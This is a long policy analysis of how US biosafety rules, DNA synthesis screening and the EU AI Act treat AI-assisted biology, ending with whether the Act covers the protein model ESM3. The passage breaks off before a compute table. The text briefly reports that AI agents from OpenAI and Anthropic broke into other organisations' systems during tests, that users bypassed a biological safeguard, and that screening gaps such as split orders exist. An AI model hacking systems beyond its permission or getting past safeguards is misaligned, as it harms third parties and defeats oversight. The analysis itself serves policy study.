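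- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's effect on it
- making the agent resistant to treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
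- creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in farming.

This extra condition matters because the rest of the definition is broad. A biological agent can be a microbe that harms any kind of living organism, so the AI-designed bacteriophages from the Stanford and Arc Institute experiment would seem to count. Their success against resistant bacteria is also arguably a change of host range. But a virus that infects only bacteria is unlikely to overwhelm hospitals or ruin farmers, so the experiment would probably still be eligible for federal money.

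The drafters describe the new definition as a move from lists to an assessment of risk. A list is easier for a laboratory to follow, but an AI model could propose an agent that is not on any list. The definition also covers unintended results if the risk of them was substantial. This partly addresses Pannu's complaint to Congress that existing guidelines assumed a researcher had deliberately chosen every genetic change.

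"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research falls between the prohibited experiments and ordinary biology. Experts would expect such work to have a non-trivial likelihood of producing one of the listed outcomes, with serious consequences for society. An agency may fund it only after a new independent, government-wide body has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the full definition.

The lead researcher has to state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is still interested in the proposal, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The independent body should then give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements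 in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern. A researcher whose project unexpectedly proves dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

A researcher or institution that breaks these rules can immediately lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. One person's violation may count against the whole institution. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception. This confirmation makes it easier to argue that a false statement about an experiment was fraud.

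Some duties extend to research that the government does not fund. An institution that takes any federal life-sciences money must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions and report each year on any privately funded work that meets them. The government only encourages institutions that take no federal money to do the same, and warns that not doing so may hurt a later application for federal funding.

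The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of medical research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director welcomed the first explicit ban on such work. But Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts are concerned the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products, and reviewers may consider a study's contribution to them. However, scientists studying how a virus might escape a vaccine sometimes have to study the kinds of changes on the list. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may not apply even where reviewers would have approved the study.

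The policy is still coming into force. One passage gave the funding agencies until mid-November 2026 (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions, while another gives agencies until mid-January 2027 (180 days). The suspension that President Trump ordered in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

### Where a computer design becomes subject to review

The July policy applies to any proposal to create or modify an agent in a way that meets either definition, even if AI or other software designed the agent. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous projects.

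Suppose a university team has a federal grant to train a biological AI model that predicts how a virus might change to escape a vaccine. The team can train the model, run it and rank the results without asking the new review body. If the team then applies for money to make one of the predicted viruses, it must declare the proposal and have it reviewed. The application would fail if the reviewers saw a substantial risk that the virus would escape the vaccine and cause serious harm.

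There is a good case for drawing the line here, since a prediction cannot infect anyone and vaccine designers need to know which changes to prepare for. Reviewing every modelling project would also take time from the few people qualified to judge the dangerous ones. However, the team might publish its designs or release the model with open weights, and a laboratory without federal funding could then make the virus. The policy has no rule on releasing models. Researchers must consider informational risks, and a plan for reducing risk may limit what they share, but these duties are part of the review of laboratory proposals.

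The exception for entities of concern covers research in a "country of concern", and research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries draw up the list. Federal money therefore could not pay for even a harmless model of crop proteins in a listed country, but it could pay for a model of pandemic viruses in the United States. The exception is a sensible way to keep American money and knowledge from rival states, but it does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

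The policy also directs OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, including purely computational research. The group could recommend new rules, but the policy gives it no power to impose them, so federal testing of AI models remains voluntary.

### How synthesis screening works

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends a supplier a text file listing its nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA. Suppliers that screen orders first run the file through software that looks for "sequences of concern", stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the order, because many people who order parts of dangerous viruses are developing vaccines or tests.

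Companies began screening synthetic DNA orders before the government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

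The Biden administration's 2024 framework made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of research funding. From 26 April 2025, funded laboratories were to buy only from suppliers that attested to their own compliance (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2024). The framework let each supplier choose its own screening software and, at first, look for matches in stretches of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, guidance for suppliers, 2025). On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

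Software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens is weak at detecting AI-designed sequences. NIST has warned that current tools might not detect some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 framework was due to switch from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers were still waiting for the promised guidance on how to do this. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November.

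### One order from a funded laboratory

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. Suppose that after that, a university laboratory with an NIH grant wants a 1,500-nucleotide gene for vaccine work.

The laboratory must first choose a certified supplier, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". Under the 2024 framework, a supplier qualified by stating that it met the requirements. NIST will now write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

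Next, the supplier sends the sequence to a screening system that NIST has verified. This step is compulsory for orders of 50 nucleotides or more, and the laboratory's gene is well above that minimum. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, which should make results more consistent across suppliers. The supplier also verifies the customer, here by confirming that the laboratory exists and that the person ordering works there.

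If the screener finds nothing and the customer check raises no doubts, the supplier makes and ships the gene. If the sequence matches part of a dangerous virus, the screener reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve. A flag need not end the order, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may well have a good explanation. NIST is to standardise how and when screeners and suppliers report. Whatever the outcome, the supplier keeps its records for at least eight years, so investigators could later find out who bought a particular sequence.

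If the laboratory makes the gene itself on a benchtop machine, it must buy the machine from a certified supplier too, and the machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Under the less strict 2024 framework, new machines were to have built-in screening from October 2026, according to guidance for manufacturers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). NTI credits the new policy with going further by making authorisation a condition of every job.

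A laboratory that orders from an uncertified supplier to save money risks the same penalties as under the July policy. It could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the government could sue under the False Claims Act. The purchase could also harm the rest of the university.

### The same order from a private firm

A small biotechnology company funded only by investors wants the same 1,500-nucleotide gene. The policy does not apply to the company as a buyer, so the company may order from any supplier.

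If a private customer picks the university's supplier, the order will probably go through the same checks, because the supplier already pays for a verified screener and would gain little from running a separate process. But NTI points out that suppliers with both kinds of customer don't have to screen private orders. The policy encourages screening all orders but provides no means of enforcing it.

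If the company picks a supplier that sells only to private buyers, the order may go unscreened, because the policy does not require that supplier to examine the sequence, check the customer, report a suspicious order or keep a record. Older laws, such as the rules on select agents, still apply if the company wants to possess a listed pathogen, but they do not require anyone to screen the order. The gene is the same in both cases, so the difference in treatment does not reflect how dangerous it is.

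### Objections to the screening policy

Three specialists gave the policy qualified praise in a *Science* news story, according to a Chinese account of that story, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought screening was necessary but only one of many measures, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

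Their most serious objection is that the policy does not cover private buyers. Esvelt hopes it will still push suppliers to screen everyone. That may well happen among the large companies, which do not want to lose university customers. It is less likely among suppliers that serve only private buyers, since they would pay for screening without gaining any federally funded business. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

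Screening is still far from the goals that Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, sets out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A certification scheme that covers only part of the market works against this last goal, because buyers need to know which suppliers are certified and can therefore work out which are not.

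Esvelt also worries about split orders, in which a buyer divides a sequence among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Only pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum escape screening altogether, but each supplier can judge just the part it receives. Keeping records for eight years helps investigators reconstruct such a purchase afterwards, and the risk of being traced may deter some buyers. Catching a split order in advance would require comparing orders across suppliers, and customers would want assurances that their commercial designs stayed secret.

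Gronvall is concerned that the new rules cover only newly sold benchtop machines. Many laboratories own older machines that will go on printing DNA without authorisation. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these machines back, but does not require it. The problem should shrink as the older machines wear out. Gronvall also notes that biologists have many ways to alter existing DNA without ordering new sequences, and that the policy applies only in the United States.

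In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening even without a treaty. American universities are valuable customers, and a supplier in Europe or Asia that wants their orders will need certification. A foreign supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive.

Of the problems critics raise, a shortage of money is the most likely to cause trouble soon. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list and the algorithm, verify the screeners, test the suppliers and standardise the reporting, all within the 340-day phase-in. Endy doubts that it will have the funds, and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST falls behind, the other steps will be delayed too, because a supplier cannot become certified without a verified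 screener to use. Suppliers were still waiting for guidance in October, which suggests that such delays are a real possibility. Universities will also have to do more, and Esvelt expects a heavy load for their biosafety officers.

### The open letter and the bills in Congress

Supporters of a wider rule had appealed to Congress before the White House acted. Late on 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. FAI, a policy organisation, helped organise the letter.

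The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asks Congress in its current session to set one national standard instead of a patchwork of conflicting laws. It presents record-keeping as a partial answer to split orders, since records can reveal a pattern across orders even when no single sequence would cause concern.

The AI executives were asking for a law that would regulate another industry. Screening would cost their companies almost nothing and might ease the pressure for duties on AI models. That does not make the proposal wrong, because screening can catch a dangerous sequence even if it came from an open-weight model, which duties on developers may no longer reach. The DNA manufacturers' signatures carry more weight, because those companies would have to do the screening. They also have a commercial interest in the law, since it would impose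 the same costs on competitors that do not screen.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and have the government review its existing biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* gives maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. These penalties would apply whether or not the violator had a federal grant, whereas the November policy depends on federal grants.

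The House of Representatives has a separate bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both face the same 3 January deadline as other pending bills. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which suggests it does not expect them to pass in this one. The merged law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. NIST would test screeners against a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones, and the Commerce Department would review its rules every two years.

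Hopkins sees rare agreement between the parties and the industry, but also several obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Large suppliers could, for example, favour requirements that they already meet and that a new competitor would struggle to afford. The rules must also keep up with the technology, which is a reason to leave the technical details to an agency, as S. 3741 and NTI's plan both do.

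A statute would also last longer than the November policy, which any later president could revise or withdraw. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would likewise put screening duties into law. But NTI's proposal would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue binding rules, so even if Congress acted early in 2027, the rules might not cover private buyers until 2028, several months after the funding conditions take full effect.

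## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds AI developers regardless of who funds their work. It treats biological weapons, which have no chapter of their own, as one of several large-scale harms ("systemic risks") that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause. A developer's duties concerning biology therefore depend on whether its model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it carries systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

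### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. This wording is open to interpretation, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

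The test favours language because the Commission considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually.

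The leading chatbots pass this test easily. The DNA model in the earlier example was trained with enough compute, but it would probably fail because it produces DNA sequences rather than human language. Whether such a model could still meet the Act's own definition is disputed, and the protein model ESM3 is the main test case.

People who adapt an existing model usually do not take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning does not automatically make someone the provider of a new model. A laboratory that fine-tuned an open-weight chatbot on virology data might therefore have no duties under these rules, even if the chatbot became much better at virology.

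### When a model carries systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives this figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the California and New York laws, and about 19 times the training compute of the DNA model.

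The Act sets its threshold to capture the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Commission can amend the threshold as the technology develops. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

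The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, number of users, and types of input and output. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of these types. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small chatbot with unusual skill in biology.

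However, Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models, so the Commission cannot use it to designate any other model, no matter how dangerous it is. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII suggests that the drafters had biological risks in mind, but it does not change this limit.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation on training and testing, which the AI Office can ask to see, and to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand it. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires providers to test for biological risk.

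Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article as amended in 2026. The article describes these duties briefly and does not mention pathogens or set a limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon.

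### A provider follows the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it at the Commission's request, with several rounds of comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this third chapter.

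Suppose a company has signed the code and is preparing to release a chatbot that gives good advice on laboratory biology. It first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess risks and what it will do as its models become more capable. The framework includes an estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest level of risk reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

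The company then identifies the risks. It must consider biological weapons, because the code names four risks that every signatory must assess, and one is enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. The definition covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon and models that make the weapon's potential impact much greater, so the company has to consider experts as well as beginners. It writes scenarios for each, describing how the chatbot might contribute to harm.

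Next, the company sets risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For example, one tier might start where the chatbot gives a novice much more help than the internet does, and a higher one where it helps specialists do something they couldn't do before. The company chooses these thresholds, but it must justify them and include a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

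The evaluation shows which tier the chatbot has reached. Suitable methods include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies such as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since testing the public version might mainly show how often it refuses. They must also try to match the skill of the attackers in the scenarios and the tools that users will have. If the company plans to let the chatbot operate a biological AI model, it must take that combination into account.

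The code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This may be enough for tests on a computer, but participants in the 2025 trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. A company that wants to know whether its newest model helps people with laboratory work would need to start much earlier or rely on results from an older model.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the chatbot, unless the company can show that the chatbot is as safe as a model already assessed, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. A company that cannot find them must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter for biology, where qualified evaluators are scarce.

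If the risk is unacceptable, the company can go ahead only after reducing it. The code suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted users, or holding back the weights at first. The safeguards have to withstand attempts to trick the model or to remove them by fine-tuning. The code also encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, such as answering a vaccine laboratory's questions about viruses.

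The company must protect the weights throughout, because a thief could run the chatbot without its safeguards. Its security measures should stop dishonest employees and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also decide which other attackers to expect, including whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service. Measures include encrypting the weights, recording every copy and checking staff backgrounds. The code waives this protection for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

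By the time the chatbot goes on sale, the AI Office should have a Model Report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report contains the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. For its most capable models, a company normally updates the report at least every six months.

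A company may redact its Model Report only where national security laws require it to. For an American company, these laws might include export controls on technical information about pathogens. European officials could then see less of the evidence on biological risks than of the evidence on other risks.

After release, the company has to watch for serious incidents. If it learns or reasonably suspects that the chatbot's involvement led to a death, it must send the AI Office a first report within 10 days. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

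Like California's reporting rule, these deadlines would probably not have covered the breach of Anthropic's biological safeguards. But the code also requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Evidence that users can bypass an important safeguard could well meet that test. The AI Office might therefore learn of a problem before anyone is hurt, although the company first judges whether its case still holds.

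### What a developer discloses about training data

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a provider used their work. A biosecurity specialist might learn from it that a provider had used a large genetic database, but perhaps not which viruses the data included. The technical documentation has more detail on where the data came from and how the provider filtered it, but only the authorities can demand to see that documentation.

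Neither the duty to disclose training data nor the duty to assess systemic risk limits which biological data a developer may use. A company could train a general-purpose model on the genomes of viruses that infect people, disclose the data properly and comply with Article 53. It would also have to assess what the model had learned from those genomes, but only if the model carried systemic risk. After that assessment, the company might leave some genomes out, since the code lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, but it could choose other safeguards instead.

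### Open weights and research models

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

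The Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid biological testing by releasing its model openly. Open release makes the code's risk assessment harder to pass, because the company must consider what people could do after removing the safeguards, which RAND found easy to do. The company might have to change the knowledge the model contains or keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, the code no longer requires the company to protect them.

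One of the Act's research exemptions, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that used a model only in its own studies would have a good claim to this exemption. The claim would be weaker if the university published the model for anyone to use, including drug companies.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes another exemption, which covers research and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption appears in both Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A developer need not be a university to qualify, and the exemption ends when the developer places the model on the EU market, even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company relies on the model for a service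 it sells to others.

The second exemption fits poorly with the code, under which signatories commit to assessing risks throughout development. A company could build a model with dangerous biological capabilities and use it internally for months before releasing it, and thieves could steal the weights during that time. Signatories commit to guarding against such theft, but how far the Commission could punish a failure that occurs before release is open to dispute.

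### Who signed the code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with biological weapons. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

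Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. A non-signatory must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows a European harmonised standard that covers the same duties. In practice, it has to devise its own way of testing for systemic risks, including biological ones, and persuade the AI Office that this is good enough, while signatories can use a method that the Commission has already accepted.

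The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A signatory that filed every report but tested its model badly could still be in breach.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now require documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall could not retrieve copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

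Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to affect its decisions about releasing a model. The Commission can impose fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, which include giving false information and refusing access for an evaluation.

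The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, those whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

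These requests do not establish that anyone broke the law. They must warn the recipient that it can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself. Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies.

In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Both had disclosed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. News accounts differ on whether the questions were the August requests or new ones.

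The case concerns hacking, but it could settle whether the Act applies to models still in testing, which also matters for biology. Some lawyers argue that it does not, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this dispute. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could probably act if an unreleased model contributed to a biological attack in Europe. It is less clear that it could act if the model was dangerous and badly guarded but had not contributed to an attack.

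Virkkunen said the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that powerful models could help develop biological weapons or fall into terrorists' hands (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She added that a company should not put a system on the market if it describes that system as very dangerous. No fine or recall under these rules had become public by early December 2026. The AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

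### Self-set limits and the burden on firms

A company that sets its own risk tiers can set lenient ones. METR's template for safety frameworks includes sample wording for an unacceptable level of risk, and METR notes that developers can change the wording because the code does not prescribe it. Two companies with equally capable chatbots could therefore make different decisions about releasing them. A company under commercial pressure could also raise the threshold for a tier just before its next model reached it.

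The code makes this harder to do unnoticed. The company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, record why it changed them, submit its evidence and usually let outsiders test the model. The Commission can reject a weak justification, because following the code does not prove compliance with the Act. A fixed limit would also be hard to choose now, because the 2025 trial left the size of the uplift so uncertain.

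Tiers that companies set themselves are therefore defensible for now, provided the AI Office has staff who can recognise a bad one. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter worried that it might not. In a statement published with the code, they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with higher pay and faster recruitment to compete for technical experts. Some of those staff would need to know about pathogens as well as AI, or the office would depend heavily on the companies' own accounts of biological risk.

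Companies, by contrast, object that the code requires too much. A signatory has to write a framework, run lengthy evaluations, pay for security and outside testers, and update its reports even when nothing has gone wrong. This burden is modest for the largest developers, which already do much of this work and must produce similar documents for California. It would be heavier for a smaller company that had just crossed the compute threshold.

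Under the code, small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Any company can skip parts of the process for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Signing is optional, though a small company may find it even harder to design and defend an alternative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations outside Europe, so a company might have to do similar work elsewhere anyway.

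More providers will have these duties if the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, make classifications easier to contest, or consider capabilities as well as compute. Raising the threshold alone would be a poor solution for biosecurity because it would exempt smaller models without checking whether any were unusually good at biology. The Commission would then have to find those models and designate them one by one.

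## A test case: does the EU AI Act cover the protein model ESM3?

The Commission's test for a general-purpose AI model depends on language as well as compute, so the AI Act may not cover a model that designs proteins, however much compute was used to train it. The largest version of ESM3 used more than ten times the test's compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. They are probably right under the Commission's guidelines, although the Act's wording could be read differently.

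### What ESM3 does and how its makers released it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Its developers trained it by hiding parts of this information for billions of proteins and having it predict what was missing. A user can therefore enter a fragment of a protein, or a keyword for the function it should have, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

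EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 and announced it in 2024. Its announcement, *ESM3*, describes using the model to design a new version of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow. An early design was 50 times dimmer than natural versions. Starting from that design, the team produced a second protein about as bright as natural ones, though only 58% of its sequence matched its closest known relative. The company estimates that evolution would have needed more than 500 million years to produce such a difference.

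ESM3 comes in three sizes. EvolutionaryScale kept the weights of the two larger versions on its own servers, where users could reach them over the internet with safety filters, and published the weights of the smallest, ESM3-open. An early licence, summarised in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, allowed people to share and adapt ESM3-open for non-commercial purposes. According to its own *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the research organisation Biohub now publishes ESM3-open under the MIT licence, which also permits commercial use.

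*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and Rives, 2025) reports that the developers of ESM3-open removed 10.6 million sequences from its data as a precaution. These were sequences unique to viruses and sequences from organisms on the US list of select agents and toxins. The developers also deleted 9,462 of the model's 68,103 function keywords so that users could not prompt it with terms for viruses and toxins.

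The team compared ESM3-open with a similar model trained on unfiltered data. For mutations in viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results was 0.28 for the unfiltered model and 0.17 for ESM3-open, which is no better than a simple method that uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, the filtering made almost no difference (0.46 against 0.45). The outside scientists who reviewed the release all agreed that its benefits greatly outweighed any risks. Still, experience with Evo 2 suggests that a later user could restore some of what the developers left out.

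### How a protein model could add to biological risk

Qureshi and colleagues use a "biorisk chain", a list of seven steps an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier: designing an agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They add that a chatbot without working safeguards could supply some of the expertise a novice would need to use ESM3.

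Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a tool helps with only a few steps of an attack. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk, but respond that small gains at several steps add up. For illustration, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of seven independent steps. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%.

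Nobody has measured the real figures for ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on its documentation and call them subjective. They also acknowledge that the chain combines some of the hardest practical problems, including getting materials and avoiding detection, into a single step. They focus on ESM3-open because anyone can run it, and treat its core functions as the same as those of the larger versions. But the filtering removed much of what the open version could do with viral proteins, so their ratings may overstate its risk.

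### The compute test

In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the first part of the test is whether training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The answer for ESM3 depends on the version. Hayes and Rives give the compute for each:

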